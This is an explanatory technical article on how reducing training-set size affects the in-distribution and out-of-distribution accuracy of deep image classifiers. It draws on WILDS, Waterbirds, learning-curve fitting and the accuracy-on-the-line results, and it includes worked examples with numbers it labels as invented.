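# How shrinking the training set affects the out-of-distribution accuracy of deep image classifiers

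## What do in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy measure?

An image classifier is a program that gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as "tumour" or "no tumour". A deep image classifier does this with a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers set the parameters by training the network on correctly labelled images. Labels cost money because a pathologist or an ecologist often has to supply them, so engineers train many classifiers on fewer images than they would like.

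The effect of a small training set on accuracy depends on the test images. A classifier may do well on new images from the hospital or camera that supplied its training images and badly on images from anywhere else. Studies disagree on whether having fewer training images widens this gap.

### Fitting and testing a classifier

Let n, the training-set size, stand for the number of labelled examples a model trains on. For each example, an image x with its label y, a loss function ℓ returns a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right label. The standard training method, empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters θ with the smallest average loss:

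θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The computer starts from some initial parameters. It then takes a small batch of training images, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch, and repeats these two steps over many passes through the data.

The formula includes only training images, and deep networks usually have enough parameters to fit those perfectly. Training accuracy is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on new images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a bird classifier that labelled every training photograph correctly but only 60.0% of the new photographs in one group. Researchers usually hold back some labelled images and test the trained network on those. This gives a fair estimate of future performance if future images come from the same source as the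 held-out ones.

A network trained "from scratch" starts from random parameters. Engineers can instead pre-train the network on a large general dataset, often ImageNet, a collection of labelled everyday photographs. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on the labelled images of the task at hand. The training-set size n counts only the task's own images, so a fine-tuned network with an n of 500 has learned from far more than 500 images.

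### One classifier, three test sets

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets for studying the effects of differences between training and test data. One of them, Camelyon17-WILDS, contains microscope images of lymph node tissue from breast cancer patients at five Dutch hospitals. Each image is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, and the classifier predicts whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. The training set has 302,436 patches from only 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals, so the sample size is very large or very small depending on whether one counts patches, slides or hospitals.

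Koh and colleagues trained the same network from scratch ten times, changing only the random seed, and scored each run on three sets of patches. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing would score 50%.

| Source of test patches | Patches | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 30 slides as the training patches | 33,560 | 93.2% | 5.2 |
| Ten slides from a fourth hospital | 34,904 | 84.9% | 3.1 |
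| Ten slides from a fifth hospital | 85,054 | 70.3% | 6.4 |

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out images from the same source as the training images, here 93.2%. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on images of the same classes from a source or condition that is absent or rare in training. This classifier has two OOD accuracies that differ by almost 15 points, so an OOD accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which test set was used. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they stopped training when accuracy at the fourth hospital peaked, which inflates the 84.9% measured there.

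The ID accuracy of 93.2% measures how well the classifier does on new patches from slides that also supplied training patches. Patches on a slide overlap because the cutting window moves 32 pixels at a time, so a held-out patch can share up to two thirds of its pixels with a training patch. The figure does not measure accuracy on new patients at the same three hospitals, though most people would probably read it that way.

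Tissue from the fifth hospital might also simply be harder to classify, in which case the gap would have little to do with unfamiliarity. To check, Koh and colleagues moved one of that hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so most of the original shortfall came from the change of hospital.

Networks developed since 2020 still show the gap. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, measured 95.2% ID and 78.3% OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 with standard training from scratch. Their generative classifier, which learns what images of each class look like and then picks the class that best accounts for a new image, reached 98.3% ID and 90.8% OOD. Several other real-world shifts caused no appreciable drop, but Koh and colleagues left them out of WILDS because they chose datasets with large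 drops. The benchmark therefore can't be used to estimate how common large drops are.

### Three ways for test images to differ

Moving to a new hospital changes the domain, or source, of the images. Koh and colleagues describe the training data as a mixture of domains (other researchers call them environments), each weighted by its share of the data. In a domain shift, the test images come from domains that had zero weight in training.

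The sources can also stay the same while their weights change. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Their fine-tuned classifier averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images in the training proportions, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups (pairings of bird and background). Errors on rare groups barely affect the average. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the data, so misclassifying 40% of them would lower the average by less than half a point. For this kind of shift, researchers usually treat worst-group accuracy as the OOD accuracy.

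Other experiments have reported accuracies both above and below 60.0%. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports 89.0% on the worst group with a network of the same design and a different training method, and 93.6% with a much larger network. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained standard networks on Waterbirds without pre-training and got 32.2%. They also selected their final models differently, so the lack of pre-training may not explain the whole difference.

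A third possibility is that the attributes of a test image are all familiar and only their combination is new. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, give the example of a network that has seen one car model only from the front and another only from the side, and has to recognise the first car from the side. They arrange categories as the rows of a grid and viewpoints as its columns, reserve one cell in every row and column for testing, and train on images from the remaining cells. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, define images from the cells that supply training data as ID and images from all the other cells as OOD. Coverage is the share of cells that appear in training.

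Shrinking the training set can turn one of these kinds of shift into another. A random 10% of the Waterbirds training set contains about six images of waterbirds on land. In a random 1%, the expected number is about 0.5, so more often than not there will be none. A combination that was rare in training is then unseen, even though the test set is the same.

### Recognising an unfamiliar image is a different task

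Many of the papers with "out-of-distribution" in their titles are about detection, which means flagging inputs that are unlike the training data. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) separates detection from generalization by the type of shift involved. Researchers mostly use covariate shift, where the images look different but the classes stay the same, to test whether a model still gives the right label. Detection mainly deals with semantic shift, where an image belongs to a new class and the model has no correct label to give.

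A classifier that does well at one of these tasks may do poorly at the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other, because it can tell cats from dogs without learning the features that distinguish airplanes. The paper reports training a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then trying to detect dogs by how far their internal features lay from those of the training images. The detection score was 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Conversely, a classifier may correctly diagnose a patch from the fifth hospital even when the patch looks plainly different from the training images. OOD accuracy measures how often the classifier's labels are correct, regardless of whether it detects that an image is unusual.

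### Core features and shortcut features

A classifier that has learned to recognise waterbirds may fail when the bird stands on land, probably because it also learned to rely on the background. A core feature is an image property that predicts the class in every setting of interest, such as the shape of a bird. A shortcut feature, also called a spurious feature, predicts the class in the training data but not elsewhere, as the background does in Waterbirds. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ordinary photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet rely largely on texture, which usually works, but they might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of its wrinkled skin.

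Shortcut features help equally on the training set and on held-out images from the same source, because the same correlation holds in both. Only the minority examples, in which the shortcut predicts the wrong class, discourage a model from relying on it during training. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists these for Waterbirds as waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. They make up 5% of each class, or about 240 images in total.

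In Camelyon17 the shortcut is harder to identify. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes most of the variation between hospitals to how each laboratory stains its tissue. But they balanced the classes within each hospital, so recognising a hospital by its stain doesn't help predict tumour. A shortcut would have to be subtler, perhaps a shade that marks tumour cells under three laboratories' stains but not under a fourth's, or the look of an individual slide that happens to contain a lot of tumour.

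### What could happen as the training set shrinks

A learning curve plots a model's performance on unseen data against n. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, warn against confusing it with the plot of performance over successive passes through one fixed training set, which often goes by the same name. Since one small training set may be lucky or unlucky, they define the curve as an average over many training sets of the same size. Their definition draws training and test data from a single distribution P. To study OOD accuracy one needs a second curve beside it:

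ID(n) = average accuracy on P of models trained on n examples from P

OOD(n) = average accuracy on Q of models trained on n examples from P

Here Q is the data from the other hospital, the rare group or the unseen combination. As n falls, the two curves could behave in three ways.

ID and OOD accuracy may fall together as the training set size n shrinks. OOD accuracy is then lower than ID accuracy, perhaps much lower, but one can predict it from ID accuracy at any n. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation between the two across models. A model whose OOD accuracy lies above this trend has effective robustness. If the correlation also holds as n varies, shrinking the training set lowers OOD accuracy only as much as the drop in ID accuracy predicts.

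OOD accuracy may instead fall first, dropping steeply over some range of n (a transition) while ID accuracy barely changes. Li and colleagues' study of generative classifiers gives a toy example. Each data point has one core feature that is enough to separate the two classes perfectly, one shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 features of pure noise. Logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, keeps substantial weight on the shortcut until it has thousands of training examples, while a second linear method puts almost none there with as few as 16. The two methods have about the same ID accuracy and differ only on the minority examples, where the shortcut disagrees with the label. Because the example uses linear models and synthetic data, it shows that ID and OOD accuracy can diverge in this way, but not whether they do for deep networks trained on real images.

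In other cases, OOD accuracy may be low at every training-set size. Uselis and colleagues found that adding more images of the combinations already in the training set did not improve accuracy on unseen ones, even though they gave their networks an advantage by selecting the best version of each by its score on the test images. Where this holds, a small training set is not the cause of the low accuracy.

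Real learning curves are not always this regular. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (Loog and Viering, 2022) collects cases in which more data makes performance worse, even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

For safety, the main concern is that OOD accuracy may fall before ID accuracy does. An ordinary held-out test detects the problem if both fall together, and a single test at an outside hospital detects it if OOD accuracy is low at every training-set size. But suppose a team tests its full-data model at an outside hospital, is satisfied with the result, and later retrains on a tenth of the images. ID accuracy holds up, so the team concludes that nothing has changed. If the smaller training set is inside a transition, OOD accuracy has fallen, and testing on held-out images from the original hospitals would not reveal the drop.

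Even with the full Camelyon17 training set, some of the ten runs did well at the fifth hospital and others did badly, and Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to pick the good ones from the training and validation data. They call an independent test set from another hospital the gold standard in medical applications, but say many studies lack one because data from several hospitals are hard to get.

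## How is a sample-size sweep run and read?

Researchers estimate both curves with a sample-size sweep. They train the same model on different fractions of the available images, such as 1%, 10% and 100%, and test each trained model on the same ID and OOD test sets. Shrinking the training set usually changes other things too, including how long the network trains and which rare cases are in the data, so two sweeps of one dataset can produce quite different curves.

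### Choosing the test images and training subsets

The test sets are chosen first and stay fixed throughout, since a change in accuracy could otherwise come from an easier or harder test. The ID test set should also use patients who supply no training images. Sgarro, Mendikowski and colleagues (2026), in *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets*, ran a large sweep on mammograms, chest X-rays, brain scans and skin images. They split the data by image because they could not easily tell which images shared a patient, and they warn that this may inflate accuracy. Patient overlap also distorts the comparison of ID with OOD accuracy, because it grows with the number of training images. A test image may often share a patient with a training image when the full training set is used, but rarely will when only 1% of it is. ID accuracy then falls too steeply as the training set shrinks, which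 can mask an early fall in OOD accuracy.

A small OOD test set makes each accuracy on the curve a noisy estimate. If the test images are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on m images is √(p(1 − p)/m). At 80% accuracy, that is 4 percentage points with 100 images and 0.4 with 10,000. But images from the same patient are not independent. The 85,054 patches from the fifth Camelyon17 hospital come from ten slides, so the standard error there is much larger than the formula gives for m = 85,054.

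Labeled examples used for testing are not available for training. For studies with a fixed number of participants, *External validation of machine learning models* proposes to stop adding training data once the remaining participants are just enough to give the external test the desired statistical power, even if the learning curve is still rising. That power is for detecting any predictive ability at all, and comparing two learning curves takes more test data.

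Researchers space the sizes of the training subsets by a constant ratio, because extra images usually help less as n grows. *Validation of genetic variants from NGS data using deep convolutional neural networks* (Vaisband, Schubert and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on DNA-sequencing data laid out like images and repeatedly cut the training set by a factor of √2. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), a database of learning curves on tabular data, used steps of about 9% because wide gaps between sizes can hide irregularities. Steps that fine take too much compute for most deep networks, but a sweep can only locate a transition to within the gap between two sizes.

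The subsets can be nested, so that each one contains all the smaller ones, as in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements* (Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2023). Two neighbouring sizes then differ only in the added images, but an unrepresentative smallest subset affects the whole chain, so it is best to draw several chains. Sgarro and colleagues instead drew a fresh subset for every run. In either design, every run at 100% uses the same full training set, so these runs differ only in their random seeds and their spread is misleadingly small compared with the spread at other sizes.

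Researchers usually draw stratified subsets, which keep the class proportions of the full data and so, as Viering and Loog note, reduce the variance of the curve. They also have to decide whether to remove individual images or whole groups of them. In Camelyon17, a random tenth of the training patches is about 30,000 patches, probably from all 30 slides, while a random tenth of the slides gives about the same number of patches from three slides. Both subsets are "10% of the data", but there is no reason to expect them to give the same OOD accuracy.

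### Training a model at each size

Training settings such as the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, may work well for 100,000 images but badly for 1,000. Viering and Loog recommend retuning for every training set because the best settings can depend strongly on its size. Jain and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each size when they fine-tuned a network on 16 image datasets. When they repeated the work with one fixed rate, the average error of forecasts from the usual learning-curve formula rose from 9.2 to 13.8 points, so the settings evidently alter the shape of the curve as well as its height. Hoiem, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks*, used a compromise that requires less computation. They chose the initial learning rate once and adapted only its later schedule to each training-set size.

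Accuracy also fluctuates during training, so researchers save versions of the network along the way, called checkpoints, and keep the one that does best on a validation set of held-back images. For a sweep, these images should come only from the ID source. Choosing checkpoints by OOD accuracy uses information about the new source that would not be available in practice, and the benefit may vary with n.

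The size of the validation set matters too. Sgarro and colleagues shrank theirs in proportion to the training set. They set aside 10% of the 2,750 images in their skin dataset for validation, so at the smallest fraction they used about 14 images to decide when to stop training. This is realistic, because a team with few labels has few to spare for validation, but it adds noise at the smallest training sizes, where the curve is already noisiest.

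Repeated runs show how large the noise is. Hoiem and colleagues model the variance of the test error as σ₀² + s²/n. The first term comes from random initial parameters and the randomness of training, and the second from the random choice of images for the subset. This form matched the variance they measured on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Because the second term grows as the training set shrinks, small sizes need the most repeats, but those runs also take the least compute.

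### What else changes when the training set shrinks

Most engineers set training length in epochs (passes through the training set), so a smaller training set means fewer parameter updates. At 5% of the skin data, Sgarro and colleagues had about 96 training images in batches of 16, or six updates per epoch. Their limit of 100 epochs allowed at most 600 updates, compared with about 12,000 for the full 1,925 images. Some of the low accuracy at 5% may therefore come from short training.

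Fixing the number of updates instead means the network sees each of those 96 images 20 times as often as it would see an image in the full set, which makes them easier to memorise. Both choices affect the results, so some researchers vary data size and training steps separately, on a grid.

Random subsampling also reduces the number of rare cases, and it does so unevenly. A random tenth of the Waterbirds training set contains an average of about six waterbirds on land, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so one subset may have three and another nine. Stratifying by class doesn't prevent this, because the rare images belong to a common class. A team that has labelled the backgrounds can also stratify by group, which makes the runs more alike. The absolute number of rare images still falls, however, and separating that effect from the effect of a smaller training set requires an experiment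 that holds the variety of the images fixed.

### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team has 20,000 images in two equally common classes, so random guessing is 50% accurate. Classifiers A and B have the same ID accuracy at every training-set size, and the same OOD accuracy when trained on all the data.

| Data fraction | n (images) | ID accuracy, A and B | OOD accuracy, A | OOD accuracy, B |
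|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 80.0% | 55.0% | 71.8% |
| 2% | 400 | 85.0% | 57.0% | 75.5% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 89.2% | 60.0% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 91.1% | 64.0% | 79.9% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 92.4% | 74.0% | 80.8% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 93.5% | 80.0% | 81.6% |
| 100% | 20,000 | 94.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% |

The gap between ID and OOD accuracy is a misleading measure of robustness in a sweep, because it can narrow when both accuracies fall towards chance, which is 50% here. This is the only reason B's gap narrows from 12.0 points with all the data to 8.2 points with 1%. B's OOD gain over chance is 73% of its ID gain at every size, so the smaller training set did not make it more robust.

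A fairer comparison measures each curve against its own full-data gain. Let c be chance accuracy, N the full training-set size and q a chosen share, such as 90%. Then find

n_q = the smallest n at which accuracy(n) ≥ c + q · (accuracy(N) − c)

The ID accuracy target is 50 + 0.9 × 44 = 89.6%. If we interpolate between the rows on a logarithmic scale, both classifiers reach it at about 1,160 images. The OOD accuracy target is 50 + 0.9 × 32 = 78.8%. B also reaches that at about 1,160 images, but A needs about 8,330, or 7.2 times as many. Between 20% and 10% of the data, A loses ten points of OOD accuracy and 1.3 points of ID accuracy, which is a transition in the sense used here.

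The ratio depends on q, dropping from 7.2 to about 4.0 at q = 95%, so the team should fix q before looking at the results. The ratio also depends on N if accuracy is still rising at the largest size. *Automatic sequence identification in multicentric prostate multiparametric MRI datasets for clinical machine-learning* describes a two-step check for whether performance has leveled off, used on a sweep from 1% to 100% of the data with one fixed test set. The first step is to find a point where the rate of improvement changes, and the second is to confirm that performance stays level after it.

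The team can use a bootstrap to check whether a ratio of 7.2 could be due to chance. It resamples its runs and test patients with replacement, then recalculates both thresholds and their ratio, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. Each trained model has both an ID and an OOD score, so the two must stay together in the resampling. If the middle 95% of the ratios run from, say, 4.6 to 10.5, the difference is unlikely to be noise. If they run from 0.7 to 30, noise could still explain it. With only one outside hospital, even a narrow interval applies only to that hospital. A ratio above 1 also doesn't show whether A is unusual for a model with its ID accuracy, so researchers usually also plot OOD accuracy against ID accuracy.

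### Fitting a curve and testing for a break

The thresholds use only a few points of each curve. A fitted formula uses all of them, and the usual choice is a power law with a floor:

e(n) = α + η · n^γ

Here e is the test error (100% minus accuracy), α is the error that would remain with unlimited data, and γ is a negative number that sets how fast the rest shrinks as the training set grows. Theory typically suggests a γ of −0.5. Hoiem and colleagues fitted this formula to 16 classifiers on CIFAR-100, leaving out one training-set size at a time, and predicted the error at the omitted size to within about one percentage point on average. The fitted parameters were less reliable. Small changes in the measurements moved α a lot, so comparing α between ID and OOD fits would be unwise.

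Hoiem and colleagues summarise each curve by two steadier quantities, the error with the full training set and a "data-reliance" that approximates how much the error would rise with a quarter of the data. Comparing the data-reliance of the ID and OOD curves is a quick check for a difference near the full training-set size, but it would miss a transition at much smaller sizes.

Results from very small training sets often don't follow the power law. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that image classifiers with 1,000 classes did no better than guessing when trained on fewer than roughly 25 images per class. In *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022), the power law began only at about 900 images. Leaving out such points is reasonable for an ID curve, but for an OOD curve it can remove the evidence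 of a transition, since OOD accuracy can stay near chance long after ID accuracy has risen above it.

In the invented example, the ID errors match a power law with a floor, 5 + 15 · (n/200)^−0.59, to one decimal place. No curve of this form fits A's OOD errors. The best one gives an error of about 32% at 10% of the data, compared with 36% in the table. On log-log axes, a power law with a floor can only get flatter as n grows, whereas A's OOD error falls slowly at first and then faster.

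Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, extend the formula so that the slope can change. With one break it becomes

e(n) = a + b · n^(−c₀) · (1 + (n/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

The break lies at n = d, where the slope changes by c₁, and a smaller f makes the change sharper. To choose the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the largest few sizes, fitting each version to the rest, and keeping the version that best predicts the held-out sizes. The held-out sizes are needed because a more flexible formula always fits the other sizes at least as well. The one-break version has six free parameters, so a sweep with seven sizes can hardly test it, however many times the team repeats each run.

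The position of a break may be uncertain even when a model with a break fits clearly better than one without. Jain and colleagues use a simpler version that joins a curved section to a straight one on logarithmic axes. They fitted it to subsets with a handful of images per class and forecast the error at larger sizes. The forecasts were off by 5.8 points on average, compared with 9.2 for the plain power law. When they moved the switching point to a third of its best value, and then to three times its best value, the forecasts were still more accurate than the power law's on most datasets. A paper that uses a fit like this to report a transition "at 2,000 images" should therefore give an interval for that number.

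Yan and colleagues test for irregular curves without assuming a formula. They compare the errors at every pair of sizes and use a stricter significance threshold because they make many comparisons. Seven sizes make 21 pairs, so the usual 0.05 becomes about 0.0024. Using tests of this kind, they find significant irregularities in about 14% of their curves, which either get worse with more data or improve faster after a slow start. The share is 28% for simple neural networks. Their curves are all for tabular data, so these rates may not hold for images, but they are high enough that one shouldn't assume a smooth curve.

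### Jumps that come from the axis or the metric

Whether A's OOD accuracy appears to jump depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. On a logarithmic axis, each doubling of n takes up the same width, so the curve appears to jump between 2,000 and 4,000 images, where accuracy rises by ten points, compared with two for the first doubling. On a linear axis, the curve is steepest at the start. Accuracy rises by ten points per thousand images between 200 and 400 images, then by four or five points per thousand up to 4,000, one point per thousand up to 10,000, and 0.2 after that. Both graphs are accurate, but Yan and colleagues criticise an earlier analysis for treating logarithmically spaced sizes as evenly spaced and drawing incorrect conclusions about the curve's shape. The comparison between ID and OOD accuracy doesn't depend on the scale because both curves share the same axis, which is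 a good reason to define a transition by comparing the two.

The metric can also create a jump. Under accuracy, an image counts as right once the correct class gets the highest probability, however close the decision was. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.40, 0.46, 0.52 and then 0.58 as n grows, on a group of very similar images from an outside hospital. The probability rises steadily, but accuracy on the group jumps from 0% to 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends replacing all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones where possible, and examining easy and hard cases separately because mixing them can also produce an apparent threshold. For a classifier, the average loss on the OOD test set is a natural continuous score.

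Some jumps remain after these checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported sudden gains in ability but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in networks' internal representations. A jump that comes from the metric can still do harm. If a hospital acts on the classifier's labels, a patient on the wrong side of the threshold gets the wrong label even if the probability changed smoothly. Whether a jump comes from the metric matters more for explaining and forecasting the fall in accuracy than for judging its harm.

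### Two recent sweeps without an outside test set

Sgarro and colleagues trained 39 small convolutional networks, which detect patterns by sliding small filters across an image, from scratch on seven fractions of each of their four datasets. With five runs per combination, that makes 5,460 training runs. They describe four rough bands of reliability:

| Share of training set | Their description |
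|---|---|
| Below 20% | Unstable, with widely scattered accuracies and many outliers |
| 20% to 60% | Less scattered, but unclear whether overfitting persists |
| 60% to 80% | Comparatively stable |
| Above 80% | Possibly counterproductive for some networks |

The first band is the best supported, because the scatter appears in all four datasets. In these datasets, 20% is about 385 to 820 training images, so the boundary probably depends more on the datasets' sizes than on the fraction itself. The scatter combines differences between networks with differences between repeated runs of the same network, and small validation sets and short training may add to it.

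The last band looks weaker. On the brain scans, 28 of the 39 networks did at least two points worse with the full training set than at their best smaller size. Nineteen of them lost exactly 23.3 points. A stratified test set of 20% would hold about 285 gliomas and 142 meningiomas among 613 images, so the two classes' shares would also differ by 23.3 points. A network would show this drop if it labelled every test image "glioma" when trained on 60% of the data and "meningioma" when trained on all of it. This is only an inference from the class counts, but if it is right, much of the apparent harm from extra brain scans comes from a fault in training or testing. Sgarro and colleagues say their design can't establish the cause.

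The study's test set is a fixed 20% of each dataset, so the sweep has no OOD test. The wide scatter below 20% is in ID accuracy, and the study can't show whether accuracy at another hospital would have dropped sooner.

In *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025) asked whether a small sweep can predict the results of a large one. They froze four pre-trained networks and trained only a final linear layer to detect each of 21 chest X-ray findings. Here n counts only positive cases, and each comes with five negatives, so an n of 50 means 300 X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. They fitted AUC(n) = α − β/n^γ to results from 5 to 50 positive cases, with ten runs at each size.

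They conclude that about 50 labelled cases are enough to forecast the final plateau. The average forecast error fell quickly up to 50 or 100 cases and little after that, and the early slope of the curve correlated strongly with final performance. Individual forecasts could still be far off. For collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis), the fit for one network predicted an AUC of 0.90 with 67 positive cases, but the network reached only 0.81 with all the available data. For rib fractures, the fit predicted that the same network would reach 0.90 with 92 positive cases, but it reached 0.87. Both forecasts were too optimistic, unless the dataset had fewer positive cases than they called for.

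One likely reason is that the fit restricted the plateau α to between 0.8 and 1.0, so no forecast could level off below 0.8, although several of the weaker networks never got that high. The method seems useful for deciding roughly how many X-rays to label, but it would not be safe to rely on it for a guarantee about one particular finding.

### Do forecasts of ID accuracy carry over to OOD accuracy?

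All the training and test images in that study come from one collection, MIMIC-CXR, so it forecasts only ID performance. The same limit applies to any sweep within a single cohort, even one that splits by patient. *Dosimetry-guided morphomic modeling using daily FBCT for automated all-in-one radiotherapy eligibility assessment* reports learning curves for up to 18 training patients and cautions that they mainly reflect stability within the cohort and are not evidence of external generalizability.

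Direct evidence on whether the ID and OOD curves have the same shape comes from other fields, and it is mixed. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of machine translation, loss on 14 additional test sets covering various subjects and styles followed a power law much like the ID one, with similar exponents for most of the sets. ID and OOD loss were nearly linearly related, so a forecast of ID loss would have predicted OOD loss well.

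*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) reports the opposite for models that predict properties of materials. For models trained on structures without fluorine and tested on structures with it, ID error kept falling as n grew from 100 to 100,000, while the already large OOD error rose. When hydrogen was left out instead, OOD error first fell and then rose. But when the test structures were those with five or more elements, OOD error fell steadily with n. Perhaps extra data help when the training set contains the components of the test cases, and not when something essential is missing. That would fit all these results, but none of them involves images.

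A team could measure OOD accuracy at several small training-set sizes and extrapolate the curve to larger ones. This works only if the curve has no sharp break beyond the sizes measured. Caballero and colleagues trained small networks to add four-digit numbers and found a break at about 415 training examples. Their formula predicted the rest of the curve only once they included results from training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points up to about 415 examples, and no number of smaller experiments revealed the break in advance.

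Teams that are cutting down an existing dataset are better placed, since they can train a model at each smaller size, but they need to score every model on the outside test set too. When Vaisband and colleagues shrank their training set, accuracy on data from their own facility fell slowly, then steeply below about 500 examples. They also tested on 1,652 examples from another facility and got 94.9%, about the same as on their own data, but only tested the model trained on all 2,085 examples. Scoring the smaller models on the same 1,652 examples would have shown whether accuracy at the other facility also held up until the training set shrank to about 500 examples, or fell steeply while it was still larger.

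## Does out-of-distribution accuracy fall faster than in-distribution accuracy?

*Accuracy on the Line* provides the best evidence that a small training set does no extra harm to OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested every model in their sweeps on both ID and OOD test sets. As they removed training images, OOD accuracy fell only as much as the drop in ID accuracy predicted.

### Five sweeps with outside test sets

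Miller and colleagues ran their main experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They drew class-balanced subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 images and trained three kinds of model on each: a linear classifier on the raw pixels, a linear classifier on randomly generated features, and a ResNet (a widely used deep convolutional network). They also varied settings such as the ResNet's depth and learning rate, so they trained many models at each training-set size.

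The OOD test set was CIFAR-10.2, 2,000 photographs that other researchers had collected by closely following the procedure used for CIFAR-10. When each model's OOD accuracy was plotted against its ID accuracy, the models trained on subsets fell on the same line as those trained on the full training set. The line accounts for 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy between models (R² = 0.99). Four more checks gave similar results.

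| Training data | Training-set sizes (images) | OOD test images | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 40,000 | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collected test set | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 40,000 | CINIC-10, ImageNet photographs of the same classes | Above 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 to 40,000 | CIFAR-10-C Fog, test photographs with artificial fog | Above 0.99 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 1,000 to 50,000 | Satellite images from later years | Above 0.99 on average, above 0.91 in the worst region |
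| YCB-Objects | 50,000 and 100,000 | Rendered objects on unfamiliar textures | 0.98 |

Some of these checks are more informative than others. The YCB-Objects models estimate an object's position and orientation rather than its class, and the sweep covers only two training-set sizes, one twice the other. FMoW-WILDS, where the model identifies the type of building or land use in a satellite image, is the most realistic test. Accuracy is usually lowest in Africa, which has the second-fewest training images of the five regions. Africa is therefore the closest thing to a rare group in these sweeps, and the line fits least well there.

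### The probit scale

The line is straight only after a change of scale. The probit of an accuracy p is the number z for which a standard normal variable falls below z with probability p. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84% has a probit of about 1, and 97.7% has a probit of about 2. The scale stretches out the accuracies near 100%, so that going from 95% to 99% covers the same distance as going from 50% to 75%. This makes sense for comparing models, since the last few errors are usually the hardest to remove. The line is then

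probit(OOD) = a + b · probit(ID)

To illustrate the formula's implications with invented numbers, suppose a = −0.5 and b = 1 for a ten-class task, where random guessing is 10% accurate.

| ID accuracy | probit(ID) | probit(OOD) | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 96.6% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87.4% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78.3% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.34 | 63.4% |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.02 | 51.0% |
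| 60% | 0.25 | −0.25 | 40.3% |
| 50% | 0.00 | −0.50 | 30.9% |

If a smaller training set lowers ID accuracy from 95% to 80%, OOD accuracy falls from about 87% to 63%, a loss of 24 points against 15. The larger OOD loss does not show that the smaller training set made the model less robust, because 63% is the OOD accuracy the line predicts for a model with 80% ID accuracy.

Whether OOD accuracy falls "faster" therefore depends on the unit. In percentage points, OOD accuracy falls faster here until ID accuracy drops to about 60%, and slightly slower after that. Relative to its starting value, ID error grows faster, quadrupling from 5% to 20% while OOD error slightly less than triples, from 12.6% to 36.6%. On the probit scale, both accuracies fall by the same amount.

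The threshold ratio from the invented sweep of classifiers A and B has a similar problem. Suppose a classifier trained on the full dataset has 95% ID accuracy. With smaller training sets, it reaches 90% of that model's ID gain over chance at 86.5% ID accuracy, but 90% of the OOD gain only at 90.8% ID accuracy. Reaching the higher ID accuracy takes more images, so the ratio would be above 1 even for a classifier that stays on the line at every training-set size.

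### Effective robustness

To separate the two effects, researchers measure how far a model is from the line. Effective robustness, a term that Miller and colleagues take from earlier work on ImageNet models, is the model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the line predicts:

effective robustness = OOD − Φ(a + b · probit(ID))

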